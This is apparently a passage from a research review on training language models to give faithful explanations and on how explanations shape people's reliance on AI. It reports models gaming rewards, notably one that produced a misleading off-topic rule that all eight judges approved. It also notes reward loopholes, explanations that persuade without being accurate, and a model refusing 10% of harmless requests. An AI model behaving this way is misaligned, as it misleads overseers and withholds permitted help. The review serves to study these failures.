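$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

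For example, suppose a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting the word "secretly" makes the model answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit, the explanation should mention that word, but it should leave the word out if the answer stays the same. The training questions contained equal numbers of both cases, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

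The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models and measured the correlation between $M$ and $I$. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. A correlation of 0.54 would result if explanations mentioned 77% of the insertions that mattered and 23% of those that didn't. The paper reports correlations of up to 0.66 for hints about what someone else believes, but it gives identical figures for a different kind of training, so one set may be a mistake.

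Models trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer became good at that, but their explanations still left out the influence and often said the inserted word had no effect. The reward also has a gap, because the software that detected mentions looked for forms of the inserted word and would apparently count an explanation that named the word only to deny its influence.

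### Training rules and behaviour to agree

People often want to know how a model handles a whole class of requests. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that its general description of its behaviour agrees with what it does. The description and the behaviour come from separate conversations, so the model can't see one while producing the other.

Their first experiment used a hundred imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. Llama 3.1 8B learned to generate realistic flips for all of them, but could reliably state the probability only for coins whose probabilities it had been told. The researchers then rewarded its statements for fitting its own flips. If the model produces $h$ heads and $t$ tails and states a probability $p$, the reward is

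$$\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

With 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads gets a reward of −0.61, while stating 0.5 gets −0.69 and 0.9 gets −0.76. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. Telling the model the true probabilities of the other coins gave about the same result.

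The second experiment concerned sensitive requests, for which no formula can score a description. The model stated a rule for a category, such as requests that involve personal information, and separately answered a request from that category. Eight copies of a language model, each with a different ethical outlook, judged whether the answer followed the rule, and their average score was the reward. The varied outlooks were meant to penalise vague rules. In early attempts, the model had often settled on "be safe" for every category, which doesn't help people predict its behaviour because almost any answer fits the rule.

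Developers can apply this reward to the rules, the answers or both. Pres and colleagues tested each option in three ways:

- Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that it implied the model would refuse. The first column of the table shows how often the model did refuse.
- Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. The second column shows how much the rules helped, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Negative numbers mean that they made the predictions worse.
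- The third column shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

| What the training changed | Predicted refusals that happened | Help from the rules | Harmful attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −0.09 | 15% |
| Rules | 92% | 0.81 | below 15% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Answers | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

After the model was trained on the rules, Gemini predicted its behavior on borderline requests with 73% accuracy without the rules and about 95% with them. After the model was trained on the answers, Gemini's accuracy was 78.5% without the rules and about 72% with them. The model had become safer and easier to predict, but its rules were misleading. It also refused 10% of ordinary harmless requests.

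The method needs both requests that the model complies with and requests that it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything from the start, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and the model's rules improved much less.

### Did the explanation change, or the behaviour?

If a model's answer doesn't fit its stated rule, changing either one can earn the same reward. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. The original model wrote the policy, and the judges found that this didn't fit its stated rule. A model trained on its answers refused the request. A model trained on its rules still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about human control over AI was now to refuse to explain how to hack credit cards or describe methods of suicide. All eight judges approved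 of both results.

The new rule is consistent with the policy only because it covers a different subject. The judges had instructions to reject irrelevant rules, but none rejected this one. An auditor might still learn that the model doesn't object to handing control to an AI, but only by noticing what the rule leaves out.

Whether to change the explanation or the behaviour depends on the purpose. An auditor wants a better description of the model as it is, so the behaviour has to stay fixed, while a developer who already likes the rule given in the explanation wants the behaviour to change to match it. Pres and colleagues therefore penalise changes to whichever one they aren't training. They still warn that the method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

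Testing the simulator without the explanation shows whether the model has become more predictable on its own. In two of Hase and Potts' four experiments with varied questions, the simulator improved as much without the reasoning as with it, because the model's answers had become more consistent. A developer who looked only at accuracy with the explanation would have credited the reasoning for the improvement.

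A model's behaviour can also change unintentionally during training. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they used those records throughout without updating them. They acknowledge that some of their improvement may come from the model's answers moving towards the old records.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to describe its present behaviour from records of its old behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a cue, using records of its original behaviour and a KL penalty to limit drift, though its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour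 better. In a further experiment, the training worked only when at least about 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour.

### Descriptions scored automatically

A separate model can also write the explanations. If the model it describes stays fixed, the explainer can't earn reward by changing that model's behaviour.

The research organisation Transluce built such an explainer for neurons, the small units inside a neural network. The explainer describes which inputs make a neuron fire. A second language model uses the description to predict when the neuron will fire, and the description's score measures how well these predictions match the neuron's real activity. Transluce used the scores to select good descriptions and trained a specialised explainer on them. This explainer, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, wrote better descriptions than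 GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger. The descriptions helped the researchers investigate why so many models wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description, so sounding convincing doesn't raise it by itself. The explainer can still score higher by writing in a way that suits the predicting model but not people. Transluce's researchers think this probably happens, though the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better to them in spot checks. They want to judge future assistants by whether people who have used one can correctly answer probing questions about the model it describes.

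Knowing when a neuron fires may not be enough to predict what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompts and records which edits change the behaviour, as renaming the parameters did for Gemma. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of each edit, with or without one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit changed, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour.

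These experiments also served as training data. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour got better at it on new kinds of conversation. But they did no better than other models trained on the same data to predict their behaviour, so they probably weren't using information about their own workings that the other models lacked.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers tested the explanations by giving them to simulators, language models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how simulators can also bypass the explanation. They can therefore be poor substitutes for human readers, as Qwen 3.6 was in the HD-RL study.

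## When people rely on explanations too much or too little

A person who has read an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the output, and can go wrong in two ways. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort the outcomes like this:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
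| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to grading single decisions this way. Someone who is right 60% of the time does well to accept advice from a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the model is wrong. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate if people accept the model's answer whenever they can expect it to be more accurate than their own. This is a fairer standard for users. But if people's verdicts serve as training rewards, the model is rewarded for any wrong output they accept, even when accepting it was sensible.

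### A higher average can hide a loss

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims about topics on Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a game in which people write them to fool each other. Some crowdworkers saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, the passages and the explanation together, or GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

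| What people saw with the claim | When GPT-3.5's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The explanation raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. Out of every 100 claims, people judged about 20 more correctly where GPT-3.5 was right and about 3 fewer correctly where it was wrong. With effects of this size, the explanation would raise average accuracy even if the model were right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Average accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether people can catch the model's errors.

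People who accepted wrong explanations often said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that agreed with the claim. Training can remove this clue, because the models that Wen and colleagues trained on approval learned to argue more consistently.

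Showing people both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but they then made more mistakes when GPT-3.5's verdict was right. Many chose the side that seemed stronger, and GPT-3.5 could make the wrong side seem stronger by inventing a fact. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by stating that he does, although he ranks fifth.

Palod and colleagues also tested two-sided explanations on their exam problems, with somewhat better results. People accepted 47% of the wrong answers, about 11 points less than with one-sided explanations, and 68% of the right ones, about 7 points less. Overall accuracy was about two points higher, which is only weak evidence from such small groups.

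### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice, because checking takes effort and trusting the model takes none. In simplified form, suppose the model is wrong with probability $w$, a correct decision is worth $B$ to the person, and checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort worth $C$. Checking is then worthwhile if

$$C<wB.$$

If the model is wrong 20% of the time and a correct decision earns 50 cents, people should check whenever they would accept less than 10 cents for the effort. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to 1 cent. People therefore have less reason to check a better model, and may miss a larger share of its errors. An explanation can counteract this by making checking easier, which lowers $C$.

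They tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. On small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves without too much trouble, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. Writing the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following the list was hard work. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

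In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But the researchers had designed every wrong path to cross a wall, so checking the path always exposed the error. An explanation that is easy to check helps only if the check can reveal the mistake, and participants in Si and colleagues' study had no guarantee that it would.

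Fok and Weld make a similar argument for explanations in general. They reviewed published experiments on 29 tasks and judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern supports the argument, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the results may have influenced their judgments.

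They also point out that a path may prove only one of the possible answers to a question. A valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't rule out another route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they expect the path to one exit to be little help, because people would need to see the shortest path to each.

Results from 2026 suggest that ordinary prose can help people check an answer, at least on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the answers were right 60% of the time.

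| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | People's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and people who read them did better than ChatGPT-5 alone. They still corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people.

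The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people first tried each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. A likely reason for the difference, which the researchers didn't test, is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question's text, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture.

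### Google DeepMind's rater study

The most detailed study of what to show evaluators is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). It used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini model had written in answer to real users. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study used the majority label as ground truth.

The researchers trained another version of Gemini to check these sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

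This fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Without help, individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

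They then tested whether the fact-checker's work could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though its verdicts on them were less accurate than people's. Ten groups of about 72 people took part. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw a debate, which consisted of two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows five of the groups.

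| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing people both the reasoning and the verdict helped them most when the fact-checker was right and misled them most when it was wrong, so it added little on average. Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they didn't make people less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong. The quotes may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong.

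The debate avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help people when the fact-checker was right. It contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and the researchers suspect people may have stopped reading. They also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue both sides, so this was a poor test of what trained debaters could do.

These results only partly fit the idea that people over-rely on AI when checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. Every form of help made people slower, so the quotes seem to have improved people's checks without making them less work. A bonus also failed to reduce over-reliance, although raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of the sentences right. The bonus did make unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict remained much less accurate on those sentences.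 People who put in more effort can see that a path crosses a wall, but they may still be misled by a plausible argument for the wrong verdict.

In another round, Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts from people who saw the search results and quotes. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Using these majority verdicts for the hard sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

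### Results across many studies

The difference between the hard sentences and the rest matches a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

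In one of these experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. In a similar task with pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. The analysis found much the same overall pattern, but people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. The authors warn that this comparison can't show that the explanations caused the greater improvement. Even if they did, explanations that lead people to accept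 every output would have the same effect whenever the AI is much better than people.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) shows why studies should measure reliance and accuracy separately. Explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

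### What to reward in training

Rewarding a model when people judge its outputs correctly can still favour misleading explanations if most of the training outputs are right. In Si and colleagues' study, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with Wikipedia passages. If half of GPT-3.5's verdicts had been wrong and people had responded in the same way, they would have scored 61% with explanations and 66.5% with passages. Developers who want explanations that expose errors should therefore train on many wrong outputs and measure people's accuracy on those outputs separately.

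They also shouldn't rely on which explanations people like. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, and the model's raw reasoning helpful 57% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, compared with 67%).

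In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch when 50 people looked for planted errors in solutions by GPT-5. People preferred solutions that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step solutions were more helpful for finding the errors. With the formats they preferred, people more often marked correct solutions as wrong, and they sometimes trusted a solution highly but were unwilling to check it.

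**Rewarding evidence.** Jain and colleagues' results suggest that quotes may be worth rewarding, but their fact-checker learned from examples written by trained raters and wasn't rewarded for persuading the crowdworkers who used it. A model rewarded for approval may instead learn to pick quotes that only seem to support its answer, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Rewarding the model when people judge its answers accurately would discourage such quotes.

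**Withholding the verdict** makes most sense where people judge better than the model. On the 1,638 sentences where Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was more confident, it was right about 92% of the time, so ignoring its verdict there would waste good information. But accepting all those verdicts automatically would let through about 125 wrong ones without human review.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which removing direct answers reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell when to rely on the model. A removed verdict also still influences people if the rest of the explanation implies it, as the explanations in HD-RL's trial often did. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning without its verdict did not do significantly better than people without help.

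**Adapting to the evaluator's skill.** The best explanation can change as evaluators improve. By the last round of Jain and colleagues' study, raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing them search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Combining the fact-checker's verdicts with the majority verdicts of unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy overall, almost the same as the 90.5% when raters saw quotes.

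Skill also varies between evaluators and between questions. On problems that Palod and colleagues' participants thought they could solve with more time, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations (64%, compared with 47% for people who saw only the model's answer). On problems where participants said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw two-sided explanations were right 62% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw only the answer. These subgroups are small, but a reward based on everyone's average would miss such differences. A simulator or reward model trained on beginners' decisions would also keep favouring explanations that suit beginners until developers collected new judgements.
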